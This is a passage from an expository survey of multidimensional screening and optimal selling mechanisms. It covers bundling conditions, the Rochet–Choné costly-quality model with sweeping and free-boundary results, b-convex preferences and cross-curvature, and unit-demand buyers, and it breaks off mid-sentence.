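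The mechanism is optimal if Z and the region where buyers receive both goods for certain pass the tests for the grand bundle, and the remaining types meet a line-by-line requirement. Among the remaining types who receive good 2 for certain, the positive mass on each vertical line must be able to cancel the negative mass on that line by moving straight down. On the opposite side, the positive mass on each horizontal line must be able to do the same by moving left. This requirement is stricter than the region test and fails, for example, for the ranges [4, 16] and [4, 7], where mass had to spread sideways first.

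In the beta example, the transport plan that proves the menu optimal also shows why no finite menu could do as well. Every optimal utility function u must satisfy complementary slackness with this plan. The plan moves mass from the origin to all of Z at zero transport cost, so u is zero on Z. On each vertical line with x₁ below about 0.062, the plan moves mass down as far as the boundary curve s₁, so above the curve u must increase one for one with x₂ and equal x₂ − s₁(x₁). The probability of receiving good 1 depends on the slope of s₁, which changes from point to point, so every optimal menu contains a continuum of lotteries.

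The same construction works for some distributions with unbounded values, provided they decay fast enough, although Daskalakis and colleagues could not extend the region test to them. For two independent exponential values with rates λ₁ ≥ λ₂, the optimal menu has at most two options besides buying nothing. One gives the buyer good 1 for certain and good 2 with probability λ₂/λ₁, at a price of 2/λ₁, and the other gives the buyer both goods. With rates 2 and 1, the seller offers good 1 plus a 50% chance of good 2 at a price of 1, or both goods at about 1.23. This menu earns 0.6148 in expectation, compared with 0.6140 for the best menu that offers only the bundle.

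If the two rates are equal, the optimal menu has no lottery, only the bundle. Giannakopoulos proved that the grand bundle is optimal for any number of independent exponential goods with the same rate. This was the first exact solution for arbitrarily many additive goods.

### Bundling conditions without transport

The result for identical exponential goods also has a short proof that uses neither transport nor the transformed measure. Let s be the sum of the buyer's values xᵢ, and let rᵢ = xᵢ/s be good i's share of s. When the values are independent and exponential with the same rate, the shares are independent of s.

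Suppose the seller could observe the shares but not s. An allocation q would be worth s·(r₁q₁ + … + rₙqₙ) to the buyer. The sum in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability of receiving a single good of value s. As in the problem with one good, the seller's best choice is to post a price and deliver all the goods to buyers who pay it. Because s is independent of the shares, the best price is the same whatever the shares are. Observing the shares therefore does not raise revenue, and the grand bundle at this price is optimal for a seller who cannot observe them. For two goods with rate 1, the best price maximizes p(1 + p)e^(−p), so p = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618.

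In *When Is Pure Bundling Optimal?* (2021), Nima Haghpanah and Jason Hartline developed this kind of argument into a general condition. Pure bundling is optimal if buyers with higher values for the grand bundle also tend to have higher values for smaller bundles relative to it. A cheap small bundle is then a poor way to separate buyers, because it appeals most to the buyers who would pay the most for the grand bundle. The condition does not require additive values, so it applies where the transformed measure is not available. It also allows unbounded values, correlation between goods and distributions without a density.

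With additive goods, however, the condition is very restrictive. The shares of the goods always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise with the total, and the condition can hold only if the distribution of shares does not depend on the total. Uniform values on [c, c + 1] violate it for every c. With two goods, a total close to 2c means that both values are close to c and both shares are close to 1/2, whereas a total near the middle of its range allows more unequal shares. The region test still shows that the bundle is optimal for these goods when c is at least about 0.077. It also applies to any finite menu, while the condition on relative values applies only to pure bundling.

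For two independent additive goods, Domenico Menicucci, Sjaak Hurkens and Doh-Shin Jeon (2015) found a condition that is easier to check than either of these, because it requires only two calculations from the densities. The grand bundle is optimal if both goods have nonnegative virtual values throughout their ranges and the transformed measure has no positive density in the interior. Thirumulanathan uses this result for the case in which the lower ends of both value ranges are high. The condition misses many cases in which the grand bundle is optimal. For uniform values on [c, c + 1], it requires c ≥ 1, about thirteen times the true threshold.

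## Screening when quality is costly to produce

In the problems so far, the seller can deliver at most one unit of each good and pays nothing, or a constant amount, to produce it. A maker of cars or computers instead chooses the quality of each model in several respects, and each improvement costs more than the last. *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Choné, 1998) sets out the standard model, which extends Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's 1978 one-dimensional theory of product quality. A convex function u still describes everything the seller can do, but profit is no longer linear in u, so it cannot be written as the integral of u against a fixed measure.

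### The model

Each buyer takes at most one product. A product has n attributes with qualities q = (q₁, …, qₙ), each zero or more, and is worth q·x to type x. Producing it costs C(q), a strictly convex function with C(0) = 0. Quality has no upper limit, so u need not be 1-Lipschitz any more, but rising costs keep quality finite. The seller chooses an increasing convex function u ≥ 0, type x receives the qualities q(x) = ∇u(x), and profit is

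∫ (∇u(x)·x − u(x) − C(∇u(x))) f(x) dx.

The usual example is C(q) = |q|²/2, half the sum of the squared qualities. Completing the square turns profit into

½ ∫ |x|² f dx − ∫ (½|∇u − x|² + u) f dx.

The first term is the most that the seller and the buyers could gain together, which they would reach if every type x received the efficient qualities q = x. The second term subtracts the loss from distorted quality and the utility that buyers keep.

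This problem has only one solution. Suppose two functions u₁ and u₂ earned the same maximal profit. Their average would also be feasible and, because the cost is quadratic, would earn ⅛ ∫ |∇u₁ − ∇u₂|² f dx more. The two gradients must therefore agree almost everywhere, so u₁ and u₂ differ by a constant. That constant must be zero, because adding a positive constant to u gives every buyer that much money and lowers profit. The same conclusion holds for any strictly convex cost. With unit supply, revenue is linear in u, so averaging two optimal mechanisms does not raise revenue and the optimum need not be unique. For example, if a single good is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, the prices 1 and 2 both earn 1, as does any random choice between them.

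With one attribute and a regular distribution, the seller gives each type the quality at which marginal cost equals the type's virtual value, or nothing if the virtual value is negative. McCann (2025), in *Valuing multiple dimensions of heterogeneity*, works this out for types uniform on [a, a + 1] and quadratic cost. Type x gets quality 2x − a − 1 whenever this is positive. The highest type gets the efficient quality, and any other type x that buys gets a + 1 − x less than its efficient quality. If a < 1, types below (a + 1)/2 buy nothing. If a ≥ 1, everyone buys and no two types buy the same product, but neither result carries over to several attributes.

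### First-order conditions and sweeping

From here on, cost is quadratic and types are uniform on a convex set of volume 1, unless stated otherwise. Replace u with u + εh for a small ε. By the divergence theorem, profit changes at the rate ∫ h dμᵤ, where the signed measure μᵤ has

- density Δu − (n + 1) in the interior, with Δu the sum of the second derivatives ∂²u/∂xᵢ²
- density (x − ∇u)·ν on the boundary, with ν the outward unit normal.

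Without the terms in Δu and ∇u, this is the transformed measure of the unit-supply problem, apart from its point mass at the lowest type. The extra terms come from production costs and make the measure depend on u, so the seller has to find u and the measure together.

Rochet and Choné show that u is optimal exactly when ∫ h dμᵤ ≤ 0 for every nonnegative convex h and ∫ u dμᵤ = 0. The inequality must hold because u + εh is feasible and so cannot raise profit. The equation must hold because the seller can also scale u slightly up or down, and neither change can raise profit. The two conditions are sufficient because profit is concave in u. With quadratic cost, the equation means that the seller's profit equals its total production cost. For one attribute and types uniform on [1, 2], profit and cost are both 2/3.

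These conditions take a different form in each part of the type space:

- Where buyers purchase nothing, the total mass of μᵤ is −1.
- Where each type gets its own product, μᵤ is zero. Hence Δu = n + 1 in the interior, and on the outer boundary ∇u − x has no component perpendicular to the boundary. Quality is undistorted in that direction because no types lie beyond the boundary who might imitate those on it.
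- On each bunch, meaning a set of types who buy the same product, the positive and negative parts of μᵤ have the same mass and the same mean, and spreading out the positive part yields the negative part.

The spreading in the last condition is called sweeping, a term Rochet and Choné took from potential theory. Where the mass is positive, the seller would like to leave types more utility. On a bunch, these types lie between others to whom the seller would like to leave less. Raising u in the middle and lowering it at the ends would make u concave, which incentive compatibility forbids, so the seller makes u linear across the bunch.

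With one attribute, sweeping reduces to ironing, the procedure of Mussa and Rosen for distributions that are not regular. Let the types between t₁ and t₂ all receive quality q. The mass that μᵤ places above a type x in this interval is then

(virtual value of x − C′(q)) f(x).

Equal masses and equal means require the integral of this expression from t₁ to t₂ to be zero, so the marginal cost of the shared quality equals the average virtual value of the types who share it. One-dimensional models usually assume that virtual values rise throughout, in which case no averaging is needed. With several attributes, even a uniform distribution can require sweeping.

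### Why some types buy nothing

Suppose the seller raises every price by a small amount ε. It gains ε from each buyer who stays and loses the buyers whose utility was below ε. With one attribute and types uniform on [a, a + 1], where a > 1, the lowest type gets quality a − 1, so a share ε/(a − 1) of buyers leaves. Each of them yielded a profit of about (a − 1)(a + 1)/2. The seller therefore loses about (a + 1)ε/2, which exceeds the gain of at most ε, so it is right to serve everyone.

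With two or more attributes, a price increase of ε drives away fewer buyers. If only the lowest type had zero utility and that type bought a product of positive quality, the buyers lost would occupy an area of order ε² at the corner of a square of types, or ε^(3/2) at the edge of a disc. The gain is still of order ε, so a seller who serves everyone could always gain by raising prices. Mark Armstrong proved in 1996 that the excluded types have positive volume whenever the set of types is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary contains no straight segments.

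Rochet and Choné's condition on the no-purchase region determines how far to raise prices. A uniform price rise changes profit at a rate of 1 plus the mass of μᵤ on that region, and this rate is zero when the mass is −1. McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane*, extended Armstrong's result to every bounded convex set of types in any number of dimensions. They showed that the excluded types either have positive volume or fill a part of the boundary with positive area (positive length in the plane).

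Exclusion can still be slight. O'Brien (2026), in *Monopolist nonlinear pricing in a seller's market*, starts from a bounded convex set of types that touches the origin at its lowest point and moves it a distance a further out, so that every buyer values quality more. The density need not be uniform, but it must be Lipschitz and stay above some λ > 0. Profit is then

a²/2 + aΞ(a),

where Ξ(a) falls to zero as a grows. The volume of excluded types is at most about 2Ξ(a)/(λa), so their share tends to zero as well. Armstrong's theorem continues to hold for each a, but the number of buyers it concerns becomes negligible.

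The leading term a²/2 is what the seller would earn if every buyer were of the lowest type. Buyers keep nearly all the additional surplus from having higher types. With one attribute and types uniform on [a, a + 1], for example, profit is exactly a²/2 + 1/6 for a ≥ 1, so the remainder is 1/6.

### Why bunching persists

Bunching arises because excluding some buyers conflicts with the convexity of u. Rochet and Choné show this by first solving a relaxed problem that does not require u to be convex. When types are uniform on the square [a, a + 1]² with a > 0, the relaxed conditions require that buyers on the left edge who purchase anything receive the efficient quality a of good 1. But quality varies continuously and is zero at the border of the no-purchase region. The region therefore cannot end partway along an edge, where quality would have to jump from 0 to a, so it covers the whole of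 the left and bottom edges.

If the no-purchase region were convex, it would also contain the triangle between these two edges. That triangle has mass −(3/2 + 2a), while the region may have a mass of only −1. So the relaxed solution serves some types inside the triangle while excluding the types on both edges. No menu can do this, because a type halfway between two excluded types, one on each edge, gets the average of their utilities from any product. A product that benefits the halfway type therefore also benefits at least one of the excluded types.

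This argument uses no irregularity in the distribution. Robert Wilson and Armstrong had found explicit solutions without such bunching in the 1990s, but these turn out to be special. In Wilson's example, types are uniform on the quarter of the unit disc with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. Types with |x|² below 1/3 buy nothing, and every other type receives

q(x) = (3/2 − 1/(2|x|²)) x.

The two straight edges lie on the axes, where x·ν = 0, so the relaxed conditions don't force the seller to exclude the types there. If the quarter disc were moved off the axes by any amount, the conditions would force the seller to exclude those types, and the no-purchase region would have to contain the triangle between the straight edges. The triangle's interior alone has mass −6/π, or about −1.91.

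Under unit supply, each option in a finite menu attracts a whole region of types. When quality is costly to produce, McCann and colleagues proved, again in any dimension, that the no-purchase region is the only bunch with positive volume, and that every other bunch reaches the boundary of the type space. McCann sketches the reason. If a bunch lay strictly inside, the seller could raise or lower u around it, so Δu would equal n + 1 nearby. The second derivative of u along the bunch would then satisfy Laplace's equation, be nonnegative, and be zero on the bunch itself. By the maximum principle, it would be zero throughout the neighbourhood, so u would also be linear beyond the ends of the bunch, and the bunch would continue to the boundary.

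### The square

The best-studied case has two attributes and types distributed uniformly on the square [a, a + 1]². In Rochet and Choné's solution, two parallel lines divide the square into three regions.

The types who buy nothing form a right triangle in the lower left corner. Its mass must be −1, which is the condition that determined the best price of the grand bundle for values uniform on [c, c + 1], with a in place of c. The triangle's legs therefore have length

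L = (√(4a² + 6) − 2a)/3.

Production costs don't affect this condition because the excluded types receive nothing. For large a, the triangle's area is about 1/(8a²). (O'Brien omits the factor 1/2 and gives 1/(4a²).) The square therefore shows that Ξ(a) can fall no faster than in proportion to 1/a. O'Brien leaves open whether it falls that fast.

Next to the triangle lies a strip in which u depends only on x₁ + x₂. It consists of parallel segments that run from the left edge to the bottom edge, and u is constant along each of them. All types on a segment buy the same product, with the same quality q of both attributes. Let w = x₁ + x₂ − 2a. Since Δu = 2q′(w), the mass of a segment is zero when

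(2q′(w) − 3)w + 2(q(w) − a) = 0,

where the first term comes from the interior and the second from the two ends. With q(L) = 0, the solution is

q(w) = a + 3w/4 − 1/(2w).

The density inside the strip is 1/w² − 3/2, and each end of a segment contributes a mass of 3w/4 − 1/(2w). When w is below √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, the density is positive and the end masses are negative, so sweeping moves mass from the interior of each segment equally to its two ends.

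The quality q reaches a at w = √(2/3), and Rochet and Choné ended the strip there, along a straight line. Beyond the line, they let every type have its own product and required Δu = 3. Exactly one third of buyers lie below the line, whatever the value of a. The seller would offer these buyers only products with equal qualities, while the other two thirds could choose any combination of qualities between a and a + 1. Rochet and Choné saw this as a general pattern, with little variety at the low end of a product line and full variety at the high end.

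### What the original solution missed

The pattern is broadly right, but the boundary is not a straight line. Simulations by Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg (2010) and by Jean-Marie Mirebeau (2016) suggested a more complicated shape. McCann and Zhang (2023) then gave a half-page proof that the boundary cannot be straight, in *Comment on "Ironing, sweeping, and multidimensional screening"*.

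The supposed line meets the left edge at height a + 0.816, where the quality of good 2 is a. On the top edge, at height a + 1, the quality of good 2 must be a + 1, because quality is undistorted perpendicular to the boundary. So it has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.184. But in the region between, Δu = 3 and u is convex, so ∂²u/∂x₂² is at most 3, and the quality of good 2 can rise by at most 3 · 0.184 = 0.55. The equation Δu = 3 has a solution when one condition is imposed at each point of the boundary, but Rochet and Choné needed two on the line, since both u and its slope had to match the strip.

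The proof requires quality to vary continuously all the way to the edge of the square. Guillaume Carlier and Thomas Lachand-Robert claimed this in 2001, but their argument works only in the interior. In *Global regularity and free boundary geometry in the planar Choné-Rochet model*, Chen, Figalli and Zhang (2026) noticed this gap and supplied a proof for every bounded convex set of types in the plane, which completed the refutation of the 1998 solution.

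### A dual for costly quality

To find the correct solution, McCann and Zhang (2023), in *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection*, introduced a dual problem. Its unknown is a function G that assigns to each type x a substitute type G(x). The dual is to

minimize ∫ C*(G(x)) f(x) dx,

where C*(g) is the largest value of g·q − C(q), the surplus from serving type g efficiently. The function G must satisfy one constraint for every feasible u:

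∫ (∇u·x − u) f dx ≤ ∫ G·∇u f dx.

In words, no menu may bring in more revenue than the products it sells would be worth to the substitutes. Weak duality follows at once. Profit is revenue minus cost, so it is at most ∫ (G·∇u − C(∇u)) f dx, and this is at most ∫ C*(G) f dx by the definition of C*. Both steps are equalities exactly when the constraint holds with equality for u and

G(x) = ∇C(∇u(x)) for almost every x,

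so that G(x) is the marginal cost of the qualities that type x receives. With one attribute and a regular distribution, G(x) is the virtual value of x where this is positive and zero elsewhere. In several dimensions, G plays the part of a virtual value with the ironing already done.

McCann and Zhang proved that the two problems have equal values and that each has exactly one solution, in any number of dimensions. They assume preferences that are linear in the type, a compact convex set of types with a density bounded below by a positive constant, and a differentiable, strictly convex cost that grows at least quadratically. Their proof, like the original one for unit supply, uses Fenchel–Rockafellar duality. The conditions for this duality are hard to verify when costs grow faster than quadratically, such as |q|⁴, so they add a small penalty to the problem and let the penalty shrink to zero.

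This dual contains no transport plan. Sweeping is implicit in the constraint, which must hold for every convex u. With quadratic cost, G equals ∇u, so an optimal mechanism also serves as the certificate of its optimality, and verifying it means checking the first-order conditions.

### The square as a free-boundary problem

For the square, McCann and Zhang allowed bunches that start on an outer edge and end inside the square, with directions that change from one bunch to the next. This adds a kind of region that Rochet and Choné had not considered:

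| Region | What buyers get | Condition on u |
|---|---|---|
| no purchase | nothing | u = 0 |
| blunt bunching | equal qualities of both attributes | constant along parallel segments |
| targeted bunching | more of the attribute they value more | linear along segments of varying direction |
| full separation | a different product for each type | Δu = 3 |

The words "blunt" and "targeted" come from work on taxation by Job Boerma, Aleh Tsyvinski and Alexander Zimin. In the two targeted regions, one on each side of the diagonal, the product depends on which attribute a buyer values more, unlike in the blunt strip.

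Sweeping again determines how mass is distributed along a targeted segment. Let the segment have length R, and let r be the distance from its outer end. Neighbouring segments fan out, so the area between them grows linearly with r, while Δu falls in inverse proportion to that area. The interior mass at distance r is therefore K − 3r for some constant K, and the outer end has some mass E. Zero total mass and zero mean require

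KR − 3R²/2 + E = 0 and KR²/2 − R³ = 0,

so K = 2R and E = −R²/2. The interior mass is positive over the two thirds of the segment nearest the edge and negative over the last third, and sweeping moves it from the middle to both ends.

Given the length of every segment, these two equations become differential equations for the positions of the segments and the slope of u along them. The lengths, which are still unknown, determine the curve where the segments end and full separation begins. On that curve, both u and its gradient must match the solution of Δu = 3 on the other side. This would be one condition too many for a prescribed curve, as it was for the straight line, but here the curve is also unknown, which makes this a free-boundary problem. McCann and Zhang proved that any convex solution of it is the unique optimum, provided that u and the region of full separation are Lipschitz. They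 conjectured, but did not prove, that a convex solution exists.

McCann and colleagues confirmed the proposed solution for a ≥ 11/2 − √2, or about 4.09. They also found that at a = 0, the only bunching is among the third of buyers who purchase nothing. As a increases, targeted bunching appears first, then blunt bunching. The planar part of this work assumes that quality is continuous up to the boundary, which Chen and colleagues later proved.

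McCann and Zhang point out that bunching also puts a kink in the price schedule at every product that a bunch buys. In the blunt strip, making one attribute slightly better than the other raises the price by more than making it slightly worse lowers it, so buyers with somewhat unequal tastes still choose the balanced product. A smooth schedule would make unbalanced products cheap enough to attract some of these buyers, which would reduce the seller's profit.

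### How regular is the free boundary?

Most results on the curve between bunching and full separation concern its "tame" points. At such a point, the segment of types who share a product touches the outer boundary exactly once, and quality is distorted at the point of contact. McCann and colleagues extended u from the bunched side across the curve, keeping it as low as convexity allows. They showed that near a tame point, u minus this extension solves an obstacle problem, the kind of equation that describes where an elastic membrane rests on a solid body. The obstacle is part of the unknown solution and might be rough, so the standard theory does not apply directly. They could prove only that the curve has a fractal (Hausdorff) dimension below 2, but they showed that it is smooth wherever the segments' lengths change at a bounded rate.

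In March 2026 two groups independently proved much more. McCann, O'Brien and Rankin (2026), in *On the Hausdorff dimension and singularities of the monopolist's free boundary curve*, showed that the tame part has dimension at most 1 and that its singular points are isolated. Along a smooth curve, the region of full separation would fill half of a small disc around each point, but at a singular point it does not. They assume a bounded convex set of types in the plane whose boundary is smooth except at finitely many points, and some regularity of u. For convex polygons, they extend the dimension bound to the whole edge of the full-separation region, except for any segments that cross the type space from boundary to boundary. For squares, the bound holds with these segments included.

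Chen and colleagues ruled out singular points by proving that the tame part is locally a curve with a continuously turning tangent if the outer boundary has bounded curvature (class C^{1,1}) and quality changes at a bounded rate up to that boundary. Their argument also works for the squares. Combined with the other group's work, their result implies that the curve is infinitely smooth except on a closed set that contains no arc of it. Whether that set is ever nonempty remains open.

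Chen and colleagues proved that quality changes at a bounded rate whenever the excluded types have positive area, and hence for every strictly convex set of types. But they also constructed smooth convex sets of types, with one flat stretch of boundary, for which quality is continuous but its rate of change is unbounded.

These results on the free boundary, and the proof that quality is continuous up to the boundary, apply only to two attributes. For three or more, the dual problem, Rochet and Choné's conditions, O'Brien's limit and the theorem that bunches reach the boundary remain valid. But no comparable description of the optimal product line is known, even when types are uniform on a cube.

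## Goods that are not additive and preferences that are not linear

In the models so far, a buyer of type x values an allocation q at q·x. This formula doesn't cover a buyer who wants only one of two houses, a pair of goods worth more together than apart, or a service whose value depends on how far away it is. Some of these cases become linear when described differently. In the others, a single function still describes each mechanism, but the average of two feasible functions may not be feasible.

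### b-convex functions

Let b(x, y) be the value of product y to type x, and let the seller post a price v(y) for each product in a set Y. Type x then gets the utility

u(x) = max over y of (b(x, y) − v(y)).

A function of this form is b-convex. If b(x, y) = x·y, it is a maximum of linear functions with slopes in Y, so it is convex in the ordinary sense and its gradient is a product on offer.

IC now means that u is b-convex. If type x is supposed to buy y(x) for t(x), IC puts u(x) at or above b(x, y(x′)) − t(x′) for every other type x′. The two sides are equal at x′ = x, so u is the maximum of these expressions. Conversely, the seller can bring about any b-convex u by charging

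v(y) = max over x of (b(x, y) − u(x)).

These two formulas also link the dual prices in optimal transport. Abdul Halim and Pass (2025) point out in *Multi-to One-Dimensional Screening and Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* that every solution of the seller's problem also solves a transport problem between the types and the products they buy. The seller does not know in advance which products these will be, so this fact alone does not solve the seller's problem.

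*When Is Multidimensional Screening a Convex Program?* (Figalli, Kim and McCann, 2010) assumes that different products give a type different gradients ∇ₓb(x, y). Since ∇u(x) = ∇ₓb(x, y(x)), the gradient of u then identifies the product each type buys. Profit is the integral of b(x, y(x)) − u(x) − c(y(x)) against the density of types, where c is the production cost. Because y(x) generally depends nonlinearly on ∇u(x), profit cannot be written as the integral of u against a fixed transformed measure, even if production is free.

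### Averaging two mechanisms

With linear preferences, the average of two feasible utility functions is feasible. This makes the seller's problem a convex program, so every local optimum is global. A small change in preferences can make the problem nonconvex.

Let types and qualities lie between 0 and 1, and let

b(x, y) = xy − x²y²/8.

Higher types still gain more from extra quality. Compare a mechanism that gives everyone quality 0 with one that gives everyone quality 1, both for free. Their utility functions are 0 and x − x²/8, and the average of the two is x/2 − x²/16. This average is zero at x = 0 and has slope 1/2 there, so a price schedule that produced it would have to sell types near 0 a quality near 1/2 at a price near zero. Type 1 could buy the same product and get close to b(1, 1/2) = 15/32. The average gives type 1 only 14/32, so no price schedule produces the average utility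 function.

A seller who can toss a coin between the two mechanisms achieves the average. Figalli and colleagues exclude such lotteries by assumption. The feasible set is always convex when lotteries are allowed, but the gradient of u then no longer identifies what a buyer gets. At x = 0, for example, a coin toss between qualities 0 and 1 gives u the same slope as quality 1/2 for certain.

If the last term in b is positive instead, so that b = xy + x²y²/8, the seller can reach the average without randomizing. The required quality rises from 0.50 for type 0 to about 0.55 for type 1, and higher types are willing to pay for the increase.

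### Nonnegative cross-curvature

Figalli and colleagues found the condition that separates these two cases when types and products have the same number of dimensions. Take two types, x and x₁, and vary the product so that the gradient ∇ₓb(x, y) moves along a straight line. The condition requires the difference b(x₁, y) − b(x, y) to be a convex function along every such path, for every pair of types. An equivalent formula is

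∂⁴/∂s²∂t² b(x(s), y(t)) ≥ 0 at s = t = 0,

for every curve of types x(s) and curve of products y(t) such that either ∇_y b(x(s), y(0)) or ∇ₓb(x(0), y(t)) moves along a straight line. This is nonnegative cross-curvature, a stronger version of a condition that Xi-Nan Ma, Neil Trudinger and Xu-Jia Wang introduced to study when optimal transport maps are smooth.

The convexity is exactly what averaging requires. Suppose two mechanisms sell products y₀ and y₁ to type x. By IC, their utility functions satisfy

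uᵢ(x₁) ≥ uᵢ(x) + b(x₁, yᵢ) − b(x, yᵢ) for i = 0 and 1.

If ū is the average of u₀ and u₁, type x must get the product y* whose gradient is halfway between those of y₀ and y₁. For type x₁ not to gain by buying y*, ū(x₁) must be at least ū(x) + b(x₁, y*) − b(x, y*). Averaging the corresponding inequalities for u₀ and u₁ gives this bound if b(x₁, y) − b(x, y) is no larger at y* than the average of its values at y₀ and y₁, which convexity guarantees.

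Their theorem assumes that b is smooth, that gradients identify products and types uniquely, and that the sets of possible gradients are convex. Under these assumptions, nonnegative cross-curvature is both necessary and sufficient for the set of b-convex functions to be convex. For the whole problem to be a convex program, the cost function must also make each product a best choice for some type when every product is priced at cost. When cross-curvature is negative somewhere, the feasible set is not convex, but a particular seller's problem may still have a unique solution.

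For b(x, y) = xy + F(x)G(y) with a single quality, the cross-curvature has the same sign as F″G″ if higher types gain more from quality. One of the two examples above therefore satisfies the condition and the other violates it. In several dimensions, the condition holds if F and G are both convex and their slopes are small enough for the other assumptions to hold.

Figalli and colleagues also give a geographical example. A monopolist chooses where to provide a service such as waste collection, and customers lose half the squared distance to the point they use. On a flat plain, this loss contributes −|x − y|²/2 to their utility, which is equivalent to x·y because the remaining terms depend on x or y alone. Cross-curvature is still nonnegative in a round valley or on a round hilltop, with distances measured along the ground, but the condition fails at a mountain pass, where the ground is saddle-shaped.

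The linear preference has zero cross-curvature, so arbitrarily small changes can violate the condition. Figalli and colleagues conjecture that Rochet and Choné's bunching persists under small changes that satisfy the condition but not, in general, under those that violate it. They proved a corresponding result for exclusion. If the preference and cost conditions hold and the density of types is Lipschitz, the seller excludes a positive share of buyers whenever the set of types, suitably transformed, has no flat sides. If either the preference or the cost function also satisfies a strict version of its condition, almost every buyer's purchase is uniquely determined and changes continuously with the data of the problem.

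### Preferences that are linear in the type

Preferences that are nonlinear only in the product are easier to handle than preferences that are nonlinear in the type. If b(x, y) = x·G(y), the seller can describe each product by the vector G(y), and the value is linear in that vector. *Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2026) explains why so few models use preferences that are nonlinear in the type.

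When preferences are linear, to establish IC between two types it is enough to check that no type on the line segment between them gains by imitating its neighbours. Leaving aside complications from indifference, Kartik and Kleiner show that this check is enough exactly when, for any two options, the types who strictly prefer one to the other form a convex set. They then let the buyer choose among lotteries over options and require the same property. If types can be any point in n-dimensional space, utility is differentiable in the type, and no type is indifferent among all options, then preferences either depend on a single linear combination of the type's coordinates or can be represented by a utility function of the form v(a)·x + w(a), where a is the option and x is the type.

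This is consistent with the results of Figalli and colleagues, who exclude lotteries and use b-convexity to check global incentives. But sellers in the earlier sections often needed lotteries, and with lotteries, a model that is nonlinear in multidimensional types generally requires checking incentives between distant types.

In models with transfers, the convex-choice property also simplifies Rochet's theorem. Kartik and Kleiner show that if the value of each option is continuous in the type and only finitely many options occur, then cyclical monotonicity on cycles of two types implies it on all longer cycles.

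### Restricting what the seller can deliver

Describing each product by G(y) keeps the value linear but changes the set of available allocations, which may no longer be [0, 1]ⁿ. *Optimal Auctions with Restricted Allocations* (Kash and Frongillo, 2016) extends the transport dual to an arbitrary set S of allocations, which covers this case. The extension can also handle any preferences over finitely many bundles if the type lists the buyer's value for each bundle and allocations are restricted to probability distributions over bundles. This adds many dimensions, since ten goods have 1,023 nonempty bundles. The enlarged type also needs a differentiable density for the transformed measure to exist.

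The restriction to S changes two parts of the dual. Moving a unit of mass from x to y now costs

ℓ_S(x, y) = max over s in S of s·(x − y),

which is the most that utility can fall between the two types. The order between measures changes as well. A plan γ is feasible if

∫ u d(γ₁ − γ₂) ≥ ∫ u dμ for every utility function u that the seller can produce with allocations in S.

Fewer allocations mean fewer such functions to check, so more movements of mass are free. Weak duality still has a one-line proof.

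Kash and Frongillo state strong duality for every closed, bounded S (if S is not closed, an optimal mechanism may not exist). However, one step of their proof takes a maximum over S where the definition of ℓ_S gives a minimum. For convex S, Kleiner and Manelli's repair argument still proves the theorem, with ℓ_S in place of the ℓ₁ distance. If S is not convex, as when the seller may not use lotteries, only the upper bound is secure. The upper bound is enough for the examples in the table because each has an explicit menu and a matching plan.

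| Setting | Best menu | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| two uniform goods on [0, 1], at most one sold | either good for 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 0.385 |
| the same goods, exactly one delivered | good 1 for 1/3, good 2 free | 0.074 |
| exponential values with rates 2 and 1, no lotteries | good 1 for 0.929, both for 1.229 | 0.6147 |
| two uniform goods on [0, 1], the pair worth twice the sum | both for √(8/3) ≈ 1.633 | 1.089 |

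The third row shows how the new order helps. With lotteries, the best menu for these values earns 0.6148, so a certificate for the menu without lotteries must use some free movement that lotteries would rule out. Suppose type A values good 2 more than type B does and good 1 less, and the difference for good 1 is no larger than the difference for good 2. Then A gets good 2 whenever B does, under any menu without lotteries. If B buys good 2 alone, that option suits A even better. If B buys both goods, A values the pair at least as much as B does and gains more from adding good 2 to good 1. So moving some mass up in the value of good 2 at A, and an equal mass down by the same distance at B, never lowers the integral of u. This argument fails with lotteries, because B might buy good 1 plus a half chance of good 2 while A buys nothing.

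In the last row, the goods are complements. Kash and Frongillo keep the two original values as the type and add the allocation (2, 2) to S to represent delivering both goods. If the pair is worth α times the sum of the separate values, they find that selling only the bundle is optimal when α exceeds about 1.24. For additive goods, where α = 1, the best menu also offers each good alone.

### A buyer who wants only one good

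A unit-demand buyer can use at most one good, so the probabilities of delivery add up to at most 1. The seller can no longer give every good to the same buyer, and utility can fall between two types by at most the largest difference in any one value. The ℓ₁ cost of moving mass therefore becomes the maximum norm,

‖x − y‖_∞ = max over i of |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari (2017), in *On Optimal Mechanisms in the Two-Item Single-Buyer Unit-Demand Setting*, study two goods with independent uniform values. Every buyer who purchases something receives one of the goods for certain or a lottery between them, and the choice depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂. In their certificates, mass therefore moves mostly along diagonal lines, on which this difference is constant. For values uniform on [c, c + 1], the best menu changes with c:

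| c | Best menu | Revenue | Best uniform price earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either good for 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 1.26 | either good for 1.583, or a lottery for 1.470 | 1.422 | 1.420 |
| 1.5 | either good for 1.812, or a lottery for 1.645 | 1.650 | 1.641 |
| very high | good 1 for c + 1/3, good 2 for c | c + 0.074 | about c + 1/(4c) |

At c = 1.26, the buyer picks a good and gets it with probability 0.66 and the other good with probability 0.34. At c = 1.5, the two probabilities are equal. When c is very high, turning anyone away costs the seller too much, so every buyer gets a good. Apart from the payment of c, the seller's problem is then the same as in Kash and Frongillo's example where exactly one good is delivered. In that example, the values of the two goods have identical distributions, but the goods have different prices. The seller would earn the same by instead selling an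 even lottery for c and a choice of good for c + 1/6.

The certificates are harder to guess than for additive goods. At c = 1.26, the sweeping step rearranges mass only along the top and right edges, but at c = 1.5 it must also rearrange mass along a line inside the square. For ranges [0, 1.2] and [0, 1], some of the mass moves diagonally and some horizontally. Thirumulanathan and colleagues saw no general pattern and switched to Pavlov's method, which treats the difference x₁ − x₂ as a one-dimensional type and computes a virtual value for it. They used it to solve all cases in which both goods have the same lowest value. In these cases, the best menu always has one of five forms and at most five options.

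### When one price for every good is optimal

For n goods with independent values uniform on [c, c + 1], Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, determined exactly when the seller should charge the same price for each good. Since the buyer uses only one good, this is the same as selling the grand bundle. It is optimal if and only if c is at most a threshold that depends on n:

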